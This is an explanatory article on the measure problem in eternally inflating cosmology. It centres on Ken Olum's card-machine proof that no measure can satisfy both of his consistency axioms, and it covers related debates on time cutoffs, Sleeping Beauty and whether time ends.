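# Olum's argument that eternal inflation has no coherent measure

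## Why probabilities are undefined in an endlessly inflating universe

In eternal inflation, the extremely fast expansion of space called inflation stops in some regions but always continues in others, and the total volume grows without limit. The regions where inflation has stopped, called pocket universes, are infinite in number, and each can contain matter, stars and observers. Everything astronomers can see would lie inside one pocket. Anything that can happen happens infinitely many times, so counting how often an event occurs no longer shows how likely it is. Cosmologists call this the measure problem, where a measure is a rule that assigns probabilities despite the infinities.

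Ken Olum, a cosmologist at Tufts University, argued in *Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?* (2012) that the problem may have no solution of the kind people were looking for. He set two modest requirements for any measure and described a simple imaginary universe in which no measure can meet both. His only physical assumption is that the universe is infinite and varied. The proof matters because many cosmologists think inflation produces such a universe.

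### How inflation becomes eternal

In *Eternal inflation and its implications*, Alan Guth, one of the originators of inflation, starts with models in which an unstable high-energy state of space, the false vacuum, drives the expansion. The false vacuum decays much as a radioactive substance does, with a fixed share turning into ordinary hot space in each interval of time. But it also expands exponentially, and in any successful model of inflation it expands much faster than it decays, so its total volume grows.

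Guth illustrates this with a one-dimensional strip of false vacuum. In each step the strip triples in length and a third of it decays into a pocket universe. That leaves two pieces of false vacuum, each as long as the original strip, and each piece repeats the process in the next step. After ten steps, less than 2 percent of the original strip is still inflating, since (2/3)^10 is about 0.017, but that remnant has stretched to 1,024 times the strip's initial length, and 1,023 pocket universes have formed. Inflation therefore continues forever, even though it eventually stops in almost every part of the original strip.

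Other models have no false vacuum of this sort. The field that drives inflation rolls down an energy slope, and inflation ends when the field reaches the bottom. Quantum fluctuations keep inflation going in these models. In the time it takes distances to grow by a factor of e (about 2.72), a region's volume grows by a factor of e³ (about 20), and the region breaks up into about 20 independent regions. If the chance that a fluctuation carries the field up the slope instead of down is greater than 1 in 20, then on average more than one of the new regions has a field at least as high on the slope as the original region did, and the inflating volume increases forever.

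Tomberg and Dimopoulos (2025) state the condition more generally in *Eternal inflation near inflection points*. When space has expanded by a factor of e^N in each direction, its volume has grown by a factor of e^(3N). If the fraction of space still inflating falls as e^(−λN), inflation is eternal exactly when λ is 3 or less. They applied this condition to a popular class of models designed to produce black holes in the early universe, and found eternal inflation hard to avoid in them too.

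Guth regards the argument that inflation is eternal as unassailable for models with a false vacuum, and as less rigorous but probably right for models with a sloping potential. Olum likewise thinks that only carefully arranged models avoid eternal inflation. However, nobody has observed another pocket universe, and Janssen (2026) stresses in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* that the multiverse remains a hypothesis.

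### Why typicality stops working

Quantum theory gives some chance, however small, to almost anything that does not violate a strict conservation law. With infinitely many pocket universes, even the least likely of these events occurs infinitely often. A useful theory must therefore predict which outcomes are common and which are rare, not just that they happen somewhere.

In a finite universe, even an enormous one, the natural way to calculate probabilities is to count observers. Suppose a million observers have exactly your evidence, and 900,000 of them are about to see an experiment come out one way. You cannot tell which of the million you are, so you reason as if someone had picked you from among them at random, and you expect that result with probability 90 percent. The assumption that you can reason this way is called typicality. Olum cites two well-known versions, Alexander Vilenkin's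 "principle of mediocrity" and Nick Bostrom's "self-sampling assumption". Freivogel (2011), in *Making predictions in the multiverse*, writes the counting rule as p_A/p_B = N_A/N_B, where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of two kinds of observation, and N_A and N_B are the numbers of observations of each kind.

In an eternally inflating universe both numbers are infinite, and infinity divided by infinity has no definite value. The idea of a random pick fails too. The observers who share your evidence form a countably infinite set, meaning they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. Suppose each has the same probability p of being you. These probabilities must add up to 1, but they add up to infinity if p is greater than zero, however tiny, and to zero if p is zero.

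A natural reply is to take a large finite sample, find the fraction there, and then let the sample grow. The whole numbers show what is wrong with this. Guth and Vanchurin (2011), in *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox*, ask what fraction of them are even. In the usual order 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, half of any long initial stretch is even, and the fraction settles at 1/2. Now list them as

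1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, …

with two odd numbers before each even one. The fraction now settles at 1/3. Nothing is missing from the new list and nothing appears twice. The number 1,000, for instance, has merely moved from place 1,000 to place 1,500. The even numbers come up more slowly, but they never run out. Other arrangements of the same set give other fractions.

Vilenkin, in *A measure of the multiverse*, accepts that it is fair to call the usual order of the whole numbers the right one, and he hoped to find an equally natural order for pocket universes. The obvious candidate is the order in which they form, but that order depends on the observer. No signal can pass from the birth of one pocket to the birth of another, so different observers disagree about which came first. General relativity does not favour any one way of slicing spacetime into successive moments.

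The choice of slicing matters because the universe grows exponentially, so the latest moments always account for a large share of the total. If the universe grew slowly, their share would be small, and disagreements about them might not matter much. In Guth's strip, the number of new pockets doubles at each step, so about half of all the pockets formed so far are from the latest step. Suppose that half of the new pockets at each step are red and half are blue, and that someone draws the final slice one step later in the red regions than in the blue. The red count is then about double the blue count, and red's share is 2/3 instead of 1/2. Waiting longer before drawing the slice does not help, because the latest step always contains about half of the total.

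### What a measure is, and the main kinds

Most authors define a measure as a procedure for handling the infinite counts. Olum defines it as a function that takes the contents of the entire multiverse and your present observations and returns a probability for each thing you might observe next. The definition assumes you know both inputs, so you can list every place where you might be, and the list is infinite. You are uncertain only about which of these places you are in.

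Any function of this type counts as a measure, even an unreasonable one, and there have been several attempts to say what makes a measure acceptable. In *Hurdles for Recent Measures in Eternal Inflation*, Aguirre, Gratton and Johnson (2006) listed desirable features, such as not depending on an arbitrary slicing of spacetime or on how inflation began. They judged that no existing proposal clearly had all of these features, but allowed that the correct measure might lack some of them. Olum's two requirements are harder to give up because they are only conditions for a measure's outputs to behave like probabilities.

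Most proposals fall into three families. One of these, the global time cutoff, starts from a finite patch of space and follows freely falling paths out of it, with a clock on each. To compare two kinds of events, one counts how many of each occur before the clocks reach a chosen reading, takes the ratio, and finds its limit as the chosen reading grows without bound. The clocks can measure expansion instead of seconds, as in the scale-factor version, where each clock advances by one unit every time space expands by a factor of e.

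A second approach considers only what a single observer could ever be in contact with. Raphael Bousso's causal diamond measure counts only events that can both receive signals from and send signals to one worldline, an observer's path through space and time. Freivogel traces the motivation to black holes, where physicists ran into contradictions by describing causally disconnected regions together. The infinities of eternal inflation also come from causally disconnected regions. A diamond around a worldline of finite length has a finite volume, so one can count the events inside it. But the resulting probabilities depend on where the worldline begins, which the measure does not specify. If it begins in the most stable inflating state, the probabilities match those from one of the global time cutoffs, so the two approaches are more closely related than they appear.

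Pocket-based measures multiply the chance of being in a given pocket universe by the chance of being a given observer inside it. If conditions are the same throughout a pocket, the second factor is easy to calculate by counting within a very large sphere. The first factor, however, still depends on the order of counting. *What does inflation really predict?*, a paper by the cosmologist Max Tegmark, illustrates this with two infinite pockets, A and B. Listing their contents together as A1, B1, A2, B2 and so on weights the pockets equally, while listing them as A1, A2, B1, A3, A4, B2 and so on gives A twice the weight, just as reordering the integers changes the fraction that appear to be even.

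### A measure that the sky refutes

The choice of measure has consequences that can be checked with a suitable radio receiver. The simplest global cutoff uses proper time, the time an ordinary clock records as it travels along a path. This cutoff fails badly, in a way known as the youngness problem.

Guth explains that the volume of false vacuum grows by a factor of e in roughly 10^−37 seconds, and that pocket universes form at a rate proportional to that volume. The number of pockets therefore multiplies by about e^(10^37) every second. In a sample taken at any fixed time, nearly all the pockets are newborn, and most are too young to contain observers. Among those old enough to have observers, the ones that have only just reached that age vastly outnumber the rest. A typical observer should therefore find herself in a universe barely old enough to have produced her. Guth draws the odd conclusion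 that no civilisation in our visible universe is even one second more advanced than ours, which he takes as a sign that this method of sampling is wrong.

The temperature of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the hot early universe, gives a sharper test of the proper-time cutoff. This radiation cools as space expands, so it is hotter in a younger universe. Its measured temperature is about 2.73 degrees above absolute zero. Guth and Vanchurin quote Tegmark's figure of 10^(−10^56) for the chance of observing a temperature below 3 degrees under this cutoff. Written as a decimal, that number has about 10^56 zeros before its first nonzero digit. No plausible correction to the physics could reconcile this prediction with the measurement, so the proper-time cutoff does not describe our universe.

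The failure of the proper-time cutoff did not rule out time cutoffs in general. *Inflationary paradigm after Planck 2013* (2013) points out that the scale-factor cutoff gives just as much weight to volume and differs only in its clock. That difference is enough to remove the extreme bias toward earlier observers. *Predicting the cosmological constant with the scale-factor cutoff measure* (2008) compares observers today with those of a billion years ago, who would have measured a cosmic microwave background temperature of about 2.9 K instead of 2.73 K. Under the scale-factor cutoff, the later observers' weight is reduced only by the cube of the expansion in between. That factor is (2.73/2.9)³, or about 0.83, a reduction of one sixth that nobody could detect.

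The scale-factor cutoff replaces an absurd prediction with an acceptable one, but the way it does so is troubling for the effort to define a measure. It changes the prediction by changing the clock, which in relativity ought to be a matter of convention. The new clock was also preferred largely because the old one gave the wrong answer.

### An open problem, and Olum's approach to it

In 2006 Vilenkin, Olum's colleague at Tufts, believed that cosmologists were close to completely solving the measure problem with a pocket-based measure. Five years later Freivogel listed two main proposals that still agreed with observation, neither of them pocket-based, and warned that new findings might soon rule out both.

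Recent authors still treat the question as open. Tomberg and Dimopoulos say that the problem "has not been fully solved", though most approaches, they say, lead to similar conclusions, and Janssen also calls it unsolved. *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026) lists it among the open questions about inflation and argues that a multiverse of infinitely many disconnected regions weakens inflation's power to predict. Researchers who need numerical predictions choose a measure and use it. *Axiverse Lampposts* (2026), for example, uses the causal diamond measure to calculate how much dark matter a typical observer should expect to find.

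Astronomical observations can rule out measures one at a time, but they cannot show that a surviving measure makes sense as a theory of probability, or rule out measures that no one has invented yet. Olum tried to address all measures at once. He required only that an observer's probabilities stay fixed when she learns nothing new, and that indistinguishable observers who are together agree about what they can both see. His definition of a measure allows any function, so a proof that no function can satisfy both conditions would also rule out any new cutoff.

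## Two requirements and the proof that they conflict

### Axiom 1: no change without news

Olum starts from Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. If a situation A had probability p(A) and you then make an observation O, the rule turns your old odds on A into new ones:

p(A|O) / p(not A|O) = [p(A) / p(not A)] × [p(O|A) / p(O|not A)]

where p(A|O) is the probability of A once you have observed O, and p(O|A) is the chance of observing O if A holds. A measure takes your observations as an input, so it can return different probabilities before and after you observe O. Olum requires the two sets to fit this formula. His proof uses only the simplest case, in which you observe nothing new and your probabilities stay as they were.

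Even that case needs care, because the passage of time can itself be evidence. Suppose you are about to have heart surgery. There is a 50 percent chance that your problem is minor and easily repaired, and a 50 percent chance that it is severe and you will probably die during the operation. If you wake up afterwards, you should think the minor problem much more likely, even though you saw nothing of the operation and could never have observed your own death. If one patient in ten survives the severe problem, say, the even odds become 10 to 1 in favour of the minor one, a probability of about 91 percent.

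A similar difficulty arises when someone's life begins partway through the experiment. You toss a fair coin at 1:00 and do not look at it. At 1:10, if the coin landed heads, someone makes an exact duplicate of you, in a duplicate room with a duplicate coin. If it landed tails, nothing happens. Olum thinks that after 1:10 you should raise the probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3, because heads leaves two people in your position and tails leaves one.

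Many philosophers would dispute the 2/3. The case closely resembles the Sleeping Beauty problem, which is set out in Conitzer's *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (2015). Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and Tuesday, and in between they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday. "Thirders" hold that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/3, the long-run share of wakings that follow heads. "Halfers" hold that she should stay at 1/2. The debate continues in Ackermans's *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (2026), which gives Beauty dreams and argues, from principles that one school of halfers accepts, that her probability for heads must fall below 1/2 when she wakes.

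Olum's proof does not depend on how this dispute is resolved, because it needs only the claim that you should not change your probabilities when nobody could have been duplicated. So he writes both exceptions into the final form of Axiom 1. Suppose that a measure gives you certain probabilities at time t₁, that you receive no new information between t₁ and a later time t₂, and that every worldline that includes either time includes both. Then the measure must give you the same probabilities at t₂. Surgery falls outside the axiom because some worldlines include t₁ but not t₂, and duplication because some include t₂ but not t₁. "New information" means an observation that could have come out differently or not happened at all, so an event you knew was coming does not count.

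In a finite universe, ordinary counting satisfies Axiom 1 automatically. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, set the measure problem aside and propose that you assume typicality among all the "observer-instants", observers at particular moments, that share your beliefs about yourself and your surroundings. They define probabilities separately for each instant, so the definition itself doesn't relate the probabilities at different instants. But if the number of candidates is finite, and none of them is born or dies between two instants, the same people are counted both times, and the fraction with blue eyes cannot change. Axiom 1 requires an infinite universe to have this property too.

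The axiom also resembles a principle in philosophy, Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which says that if you are certain you will give an event probability 1/3 tomorrow, you should give it 1/3 today. The Sleeping Beauty problem challenges this principle, and Adam Elga took it as a counterexample, but Beauty is given a drug that destroys memories. Conitzer most harshly criticizes rules that make someone's probability shift predictably while she stays awake and forgets nothing, and nobody in Olum's imaginary universe forgets anything.

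### Axiom 2: agreement among people who are together

Under the general form of Olum's consistency axiom, observers who are together and share their knowledge should agree on the probabilities of future events. The proof needs less, so the final version covers only indistinguishable observers in one place, who must all assign the same probability to any event that they can all observe.

Without Axiom 2, indistinguishable observers could disagree even though a measure gives the same output for the same evidence, because "I" refers to a different person for each of them. Suppose you and another person, with identical evidence, know that exactly one of you has won the lottery. The measure gives each of you the same probability p for "I have won". You therefore assign probability p to your own win and 1 − p to hers, while she assigns p to her own. The two of you agree about her chances only if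 p = 1/2. If the measure set p at 1/3, each of you would consider the other the likely winner.

The philosopher John Pittard, whose view Conitzer reports, defends a version of halfing in which two participants in an experiment should hold different probabilities even though they have the same information and can talk as much as they like. Conitzer replies that an outsider could easily make money from them. In the lottery case, if you and your companion each put your own chance of winning at 1/3, each of you should be glad to sell, for 40 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the seller wins. An outsider can buy both tickets for 80 cents and is certain to collect a dollar. Someone determined to reject Axiom 2 can still adopt Pittard's position, but must then accept that the participants are open to a guaranteed joint loss.

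### The card machine

At 1:00 a machine makes three observers. One has a blue card in her pocket and two have red cards, and they are otherwise identical. None has looked at her card. Each has her own bedroom, and the bedrooms open onto a shared living room where the three can talk. The machine makes another set at 2:00, another at 3:00, and so on forever. Everyone knows all this, but no one knows when the machine made her, because each bedroom clock starts at 12:00 when its occupant comes into existence.

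The observers later go back to their bedrooms and the doors close. The machine silently rearranges the bedrooms into apartments for two. Of the two red observers from step N, one will share an apartment with the blue observer from step 2N − 1 and the other with the blue observer from step 2N. When a bedroom clock reads 12:30, the door opens and the occupant meets her new neighbour.

| Step N | One red meets the blue of step | The other red meets the blue of step | Hours each red must wait for her partner's creation |
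|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 and 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 and 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | 3 and 4 |
| 100 | 199 | 200 | 99 and 100 |

Nobody is left over. The blue from step 7 gets one red from step 4, the blue from step 8 gets the other, and the same rule gives every other blue a partner. Every apartment now holds one blue and one red, although the machine makes two reds for every blue. This works because the supply never runs out, which is also why one can list the whole numbers with two odds before each even.

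The reds must not notice that they are waiting. When the machine makes a blue observer, her partner already exists, so anyone who sat through a long wait would know that her card was red. Olum therefore makes time run slower in the reds' rooms, which gravity could do in principle, so that both partners' clocks reach 12:30 together. For the red from step 100 who waits 100 hours, 100.5 hours pass outside while her clock advances half an hour, a slowdown by a factor of 201. She cannot notice the slowdown because her thoughts slow down with her clock.

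### The proof

Let p be the probability that a measure gives you at 12:00 for having a blue card, and q the probability it gives you at 12:30. Then

3p = 1, by Axiom 2 among the original three

2q = 1, by Axiom 2 among the new pair

p = q, by Axiom 1

and no numbers p and q satisfy all three equations, since p would have to be 1/3, q would have to be 1/2, and the two would have to be equal.

The equation 3p = 1 comes from the conversation in the living room. Your two roommates have the same evidence as you, so each gives her own card probability p of being blue. You must agree with them, so you also give each of their cards probability p. Since exactly one of the three cards is blue, the three probabilities add up to 1. The same reasoning in an apartment for two gives 2q = 1.

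The equation p = q holds only if the half hour between 12:00 and 12:30 meets the conditions of Axiom 1. The doors open at 12:30 on everyone's clock, whatever her card, as everyone knew in advance. Your new neighbour looks identical to your old ones and knows no more than you do. You knew from the start that you would go from a group of three to a group of two, and how the machine would form the pairs, but you didn't know then and don't know now which pair is yours.

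The condition on worldlines is the easiest to get wrong. Every red observer reaches 12:30 after a finite wait, so reaching 12:30 is not evidence of a blue card, whereas waking up is evidence of a minor heart problem. It can look like evidence because, seen from outside, there are always some reds who have not yet reached 12:30. When the machine has just made its hundredth set, 300 observers exist, and 100 of them, all red, have no partner yet. Some reds would never reach 12:30 only if time came to an end. In Olum's universe it never does, so every worldline that includes 12:00 on its own clock also includes 12:30.

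Another doubt about p = q comes from work on how beliefs should change over time. Some beliefs, such as "it is noon", become false even if you learn nothing new. *Diachronic Norms for Self-Locating Beliefs* (2017) rejects ordinary Bayesian updating as an adequate rule for such beliefs. Schwarz, in *Changing minds in a changing world*, proposes a rule that combines Bayesian updating with a shift from each place and time you might occupy to the next point at which information arrives. This rule does not remove the conflict, because your card keeps its colour. The shift carries each candidate observer from 12:00 to 12:30 with the same card and the same probability, so the total for blue remains 1/3.

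### What the proof does not assume

Vanchurin (2014), in *The Continuum of Discrete Trajectories in Eternal Inflation*, blames the measure problem on countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of exclusive possibilities must add up to the probability that one of them is true, even when there are infinitely many. This rule forbids giving every observer in an infinite list the same chance of being you. The philosophers Dorr and Arntzenius (2016), in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, require only finite additivity, which limits the rule to finitely many possibilities. Each observer can then have probability zero while the whole infinite class has probability 1.

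That move avoids the simplest form of the problem, but it doesn't answer Olum's proof, because the longest sum in the proof has only three terms. Vanchurin's own remedy is to define probabilities on a continuum of infinite trajectories through the inflating universe, and he accepts that some questions then have no answer. Olum's definition of a measure doesn't allow this for the cards, because a measure must give a probability for anything you might observe next, and you could look at the card in your pocket.

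The proof derives 1/3 from Axiom 2, so it does not need to assume that the three roommates are interchangeable. An earlier draft derived 1/3 from the symmetry of the creation process. Olum dropped that argument in the published version because the machine later treats the observers differently according to their cards, and it is unclear whether a symmetry argument may ignore that. He could have added an axiom that a measure must not depend on future events, but this would have ruled out some measures then under serious consideration, including the causal patch measure. A defender of one of those measures could have rejected the proof for that reason alone.

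Because Olum pairs only people who actually meet, the proof also does not rely on permutation-invariance, the much stronger principle that any one-to-one matching of observers must leave probabilities unchanged.

### Ever longer waits, and how to avoid them

The waits in the steady machine's table grow without limit, and no other pairing would prevent this. Suppose no red may wait more than D steps for her partner's creation. By step N, all 2(N − D) reds from the first N − D steps must have partners, but the machine has made only N blues. This is impossible once N exceeds 2D, because 2(N − D) is then greater than N. With a limit of 24 hours, for instance, the pairing fails at step 49, when the 50 reds from the first 25 steps need partners and only 49 blues exist.

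Dorr and Arntzenius imagine an infinite chessboard of black and white houses, with one person locked inside each from birth. They think you should give probability 1/2 to being in a black house, and they defend this answer by taking the proportion within larger and larger spheres. Their rule requires a finite upper limit on how far people travel in their lives. Without that limit, the answer can depend on whether one counts only the people whose whole lives fall inside a sphere or everyone who ever enters it. Olum's steady machine violates the equivalent condition for time, which is a limit on the delays. A critic could say that 1/3 is the right answer for any rearrangement that meets this condition, and that it matters little if probabilities are not well behaved when the delays have no limit.

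This reply fails when the number of observers grows exponentially. In Olum's second version, the machine makes 2^(N−1) blue and 2^N red observers at step N, starting with one blue and two reds, then two and four, then four and eight. Each step still has two reds for each blue, so the machine can still house them in threes. But the number of reds at step N equals the number of blues at step N + 1, so each red can pair with a blue made one hour later. The slowdown is now a factor of 3 for every red, with half an hour passing inside while 1.5 hours pass outside.

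The contrast between the two machines is an instance of a general theorem. *Amenability and paradoxical decompositions for pseudogroups and for discrete metric spaces* (2016) considers sets of points in which every bounded region contains finitely many, and ways of averaging over the whole set that stay the same when every point moves by less than some fixed distance. Such an average exists exactly when "doubling" is impossible, meaning that no moves of limited length can bring at least two points to every place. If the distance between two observers is the time between their creation, steady production does not allow doubling, for much the same reason that the 24-hour scheme failed. A population that doubles every hour does allow it, because moving everyone back one hour puts two observers in each place.

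Eternal inflation is like the exponential machine, because on Guth's figures the false vacuum doubles in volume in a tiny fraction of a second. For the counting, a very short delay would be enough, although nothing in ordinary models of inflation shuffles observers as the machine does.

Olum's exponential version has a small gap, which he does not mention. The reds of each step pair with the blues of the next, but no step comes before step 1, so its single blue observer has no partner. When her door opens, she finds nobody there and knows that her card is blue. Everyone else finds a neighbour and learns that she is not that observer. Strictly speaking, this is new information, so the final form of Axiom 1 no longer applies.

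Bayes's rule in its general form still applies. Let ε be the probability, at 12:00, that you are the unpaired blue. Once you find a neighbour, the probability that your card is blue becomes (1/3 − ε)/(1 − ε). This equals 1/3 if ε is zero and is smaller if ε is positive, so a positive ε moves the probability further from the 1/2 that the pairs require.

A slight change to the pairing also closes the gap completely. In each step, one blue pairs with a red from the same step. The remaining 2^N − 1 reds at step N wait an hour for the remaining 2^N − 1 blues of step N + 1. Everyone then has a partner, nobody waits more than an hour, and the proof works with Axiom 1 exactly as Olum wrote it.

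## Time cutoffs: time ends, or probabilities change without news

A global time cutoff is a measure in Olum's sense, so it must violate one of his two axioms when applied to the card machine. The choice of clock determines which axiom it violates.

### Two clocks for the card machine

Suppose the cutoff uses external time, read from a clock outside all the rooms, and the count stops at 10:59, after ten steps. To find the chance of a blue card for someone whose own clock reads 12:00, the measure counts everyone whose clock has shown 12:00 by the cutoff. That is 30 people, 10 of them blue, so the chance is 1/3. Only 20 people have reached 12:30 on their own clocks. They are the 10 blues and their partners, the 10 reds from steps 1 to 5, so the chance at 12:30 is 1/2. The 10 reds from steps 6 to 10 are still waiting for blues that the machine has not yet made. A later cutoff gives the same fractions.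 An observer's probability therefore rises from 1/3 to 1/2 although she has learned nothing, which violates Axiom 1.

Olum also tries a cutoff that adds the time before an observer's creation to the time she has lived by her own clock. The long waits then do not matter, so the same 30 people count at 12:00 and at 12:30, and the chance of blue stays at 1/3. But 10 of them now share apartments with blues from steps 11 to 20, who fall outside the count. An observer looking at her neighbour must treat three cases as equally likely: her own card is blue, her neighbour's card is blue, or her own card is red and her neighbour does not count. Each member of a pair gives herself a 1/3 chance of blue and the other a 2/3 chance, so Axiom 2 fails. Olum compares the uncounted neighbours to philosophical zombies, who behave exactly like people but have no experiences, so you could not turn out to be one.

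Before Olum's paper, two groups of physicists had encountered the shift from 1/3 to 1/2 in another form and drawn opposite conclusions from it.

### If time really ends

Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues (2010), in *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end*, argued that the cutoff is a real event that could happen to you. They imagine observers who are born when their watches show 1 o'clock and die just after they show 2. Wherever the cutoff falls, some observers have seen 1 o'clock but not 2. Because the population grows exponentially, the share of observers in this group approaches 1 − e^(−γΔt) as the cutoff moves later, where Δt is the interval between the two sightings on the cutoff's clock and γ, the growth rate, is about 3. For an interval of 0.1, the share is about 26 percent.

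Bousso and colleagues use two finite, exponentially growing civilisations to answer the objection that these interrupted lives are an artefact of where the counting stops. In one, births stop on a certain date, but everyone already alive goes on to see 2 o'clock. In the other, a comet kills everyone on that date. Records that stop before that date look the same for both, with many people who have seen 1 o'clock but not yet 2. Only the full history shows whether the unfinished lives are an artefact, as in the first civilisation, or a real possibility, as in the second. In eternal inflation the full history is infinite and contains no definite proportions, which is why physicists wanted a cutoff. Bousso and colleagues conclude that the cutoff defines the ensemble, interrupted lives included, rather than sampling from a larger one.

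The causal patch measure counts only events that could send a signal to the endpoint of a single worldline, and accelerating expansion gradually carries galaxies out of the region containing those events. Bousso and colleagues average over the places our galaxy might occupy in that region and find an expected 5.3 billion years before time ends for us, with a 50 percent chance that it ends within 3.7 billion. The scale-factor cutoff gives an expected time of about 5 billion years and a 50 percent chance of an end within 3.3 billion. Under the proper-time cutoff, time would almost certainly end within the next second, which is the youngness problem again. Under the causal patch measure, nobody could see time end for something else, because anyone positioned to see it would reach the boundary first.

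An end of time removes the conflict in the card machine. If the universe stops at 10:59, 20 of the 30 people created meet a partner, and time ends for the other 10 while they wait. Every blue reaches 12:30 but only half the reds do, so Bayes's rule turns odds of 1 to 2 for blue into even odds. The opening door is now news because it shows that time has not ended, so both axioms hold.

They hold because this universe is finite, and Olum objects that a finite universe needs no measure, since you can simply count everyone. He also sees no reason to introduce a cutoff to handle an infinite universe and then declare it a physical boundary that makes the universe finite. One could as well conclude that inflation is not eternal, or that the universe is a simulation on a very large but finite computer. Bousso and colleagues credit Olum with the computer comparison and adopt it, without the simulators,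 as one way to picture their result.

Their argument is explicitly conditional. If inflation is eternal, if a purely geometric cutoff defines probabilities, and if those probabilities are relative frequencies, then time can end. Someone who finds the conclusion incredible can treat the argument as evidence against geometric cutoffs. Freivogel, one of the four authors, wrote the following year that predicting an end of time without an obvious physical mechanism "seems wrong", although he thought avoiding that prediction would take a radical change in approach.

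Bousso and colleagues mention a less drastic repair, a cutoff surface that bends around every observer so that it never interrupts a life. They doubt that any well-defined rule could produce such a surface, because the rule would have to take account of matter as well as geometry. The repair would not help with the card machine anyway, because a finite count that includes whole lives still leaves some people talking to uncounted partners. Adding those partners brings in their old roommates, whose own partners come from steps about twice as late, and so on without end.

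### If time continues and the odds change anyway

Guth and Vanchurin keep time infinite and accept the shift in probability. In their example, an experimenter tosses a fair coin to decide which of two subjects naps for one minute and which naps for one hour. Both fall asleep without seeing the result. "Minute" and "hour" stand for any two periods, and the universe expands by a factor Z, taken here to be 99, in the 59 minutes between the two alarms.

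Experiments like this take place all over the multiverse, and their number grows with its volume. Short naps that end before a cutoff include all those that began more than a minute before it, while long naps must have begun more than an hour before it, when there were far fewer experiments. As a result, short-nap awakenings outnumber long-nap awakenings by 99 to 1. A subject who wakes without knowing the time should therefore give odds of 99 to 1 that his nap was short, even though a fair coin decided its length. If he goes back to sleep without learning which nap he had, and the experimenter wakes every subject again just over an hour after the toss, his odds return to even, because equal numbers of short-nap and long-nap subjects reach this second awakening before the cutoff.

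Bousso and colleagues take this as support for an end of time. On their reading, 98 of every 99 long sleepers who get through the first minute never wake, so waking is strong evidence of a short nap. They argue that if everyone wakes, the people who fall asleep and the people who wake up are the same people, so the proportions of short and long sleepers must be the same in both groups.

Guth and Vanchurin reply that this last step holds only for finite groups. Suppose each experiment produces a "heads" report, released after a minute, and a "tails" report, released after an hour. Half of the reports are heads when counted in the order they were written. But two heads might arrive for each tails, so two thirds are heads when counted in order of arrival. As with the reordered whole numbers, the fraction changes even though no report is missing. They call this time-delay bias, which occurs when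 the delay before a result appears depends on the result, so that the measure gives more weight to the result with the shorter delay.

They also dispute the claim that the cutoff defines what exists. A finite starting state and a law that produces each moment from the one before can specify an infinite multiverse, much as the rule "add one" specifies all the whole numbers. This requires no measure, and nobody in the resulting universe reaches a cutoff. The share of observers at the cutoff never falls to zero. Similarly, however large N is, half of the whole numbers up to N exceed N when doubled, but no one infers from this that some numbers are too large to double.

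This seems a good answer to the two civilisations. Bousso and colleagues want to use proportions to decide whether interrupted lives are real, but if the laws of physics carry everyone from 1 o'clock to 2, there are no interrupted lives to count. A cutoff does not by itself force time to end, which is all Guth and Vanchurin claim. They defend cutoffs as consistent, not as correct, and they concede that if time does end, that explains why counting gives the right probabilities, whereas their own rule is only a prescription.

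### Bets that balance

To check consistency, Guth and Vanchurin ask which bets would break even across the whole region before the cutoff. If Z is 99, a subject who always bets on heads, the short nap, should risk $99 to win $1 if the bet settles when he wakes, but $1 to win $1 if it settles at the end of the hour. Three groups matter at any moment.

| | Short nappers who have just woken | Long nappers who have just woken | Short nappers who woke 59 minutes ago |
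|---|---|---|---|
| Relative number | 99 | 1 | 1 |
| Bet paid on waking | +$1 each | −$99 each | no payment |
| Bet paid at one hour | no payment | −$1 each | +$1 each |

Both rows of payments add up to zero, so the two sets of odds do not contradict each other.

The experimenter stays awake throughout, and for her the coin is fair. Suppose a subject offers her a bet in which, when he wakes, he pays her $1 if his nap was short and she pays him $99 if it was long. The bet is even at the odds he assigns on waking, but by her reckoning she has equal chances of gaining $1 and losing $99, an average loss of $49. Guth and Vanchurin show that she breaks even only if money earns interest at the rate the multiverse expands, so that a dollar deposited at one minute becomes $99 by the end of the hour. They prove this for any bet whose payment date depends on the outcome.

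A balance of this kind may not tell one person what to do. If 50 pairs of subjects start together and all accept the waking bet, then by the end of the hour 50 people have won $1 each and 50 have lost $99 each, a combined loss of $4,900. The multiverse as a whole breaks even only because far more people have started later and are winning their dollars after short naps, and those winnings don't help the people who lost. A defender can say that grouping people by when they started is just one more way to order an infinite set. Still, every subject knows that the coin was fair and that both members of his pair will wake.

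The paper comes closest to personal advice when it discusses a subject whose rent is due an hour after the toss. He cares about his money at that time, so he uses the even odds for that time and his bank's actual interest rate. The authors remark that he gets the same answer he would have reached without knowing about the multiverse. They add that the measure does not determine anyone's preferences about when to be paid. The bias toward early times matters to a person directly only if he loses track of how much time has passed, and it gives him no reason to expect to die young.

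### The tiger and the two doors

Olum also gives an example in which a life is at stake instead of money. You are standing outside your house at noon, knowing that exactly one of its two doors is locked. Your measure gives a 99 percent chance that the front door is unlocked. You also know that at 12:00:10 it will instead give a 99 percent chance that the back door is unlocked, although nobody will touch the locks and you will learn nothing. Slow clocks like those in the card machine could cause this. If only the people with an unlocked front door were delayed, the multiverse would have to grow by a factor of 9,801 during the delay to change the odds from 99 to 1 to 1 to 99.

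A hungry tiger appears at 12:00:01, and either door is a ten-second run away. If you run to the front door, you will be nearly certain by the time you arrive that it is locked. If you run to the back door, you are already nearly certain when you set out that it is locked. Olum considers both choices absurd and concludes that a measure must not change probabilities merely because time passes.

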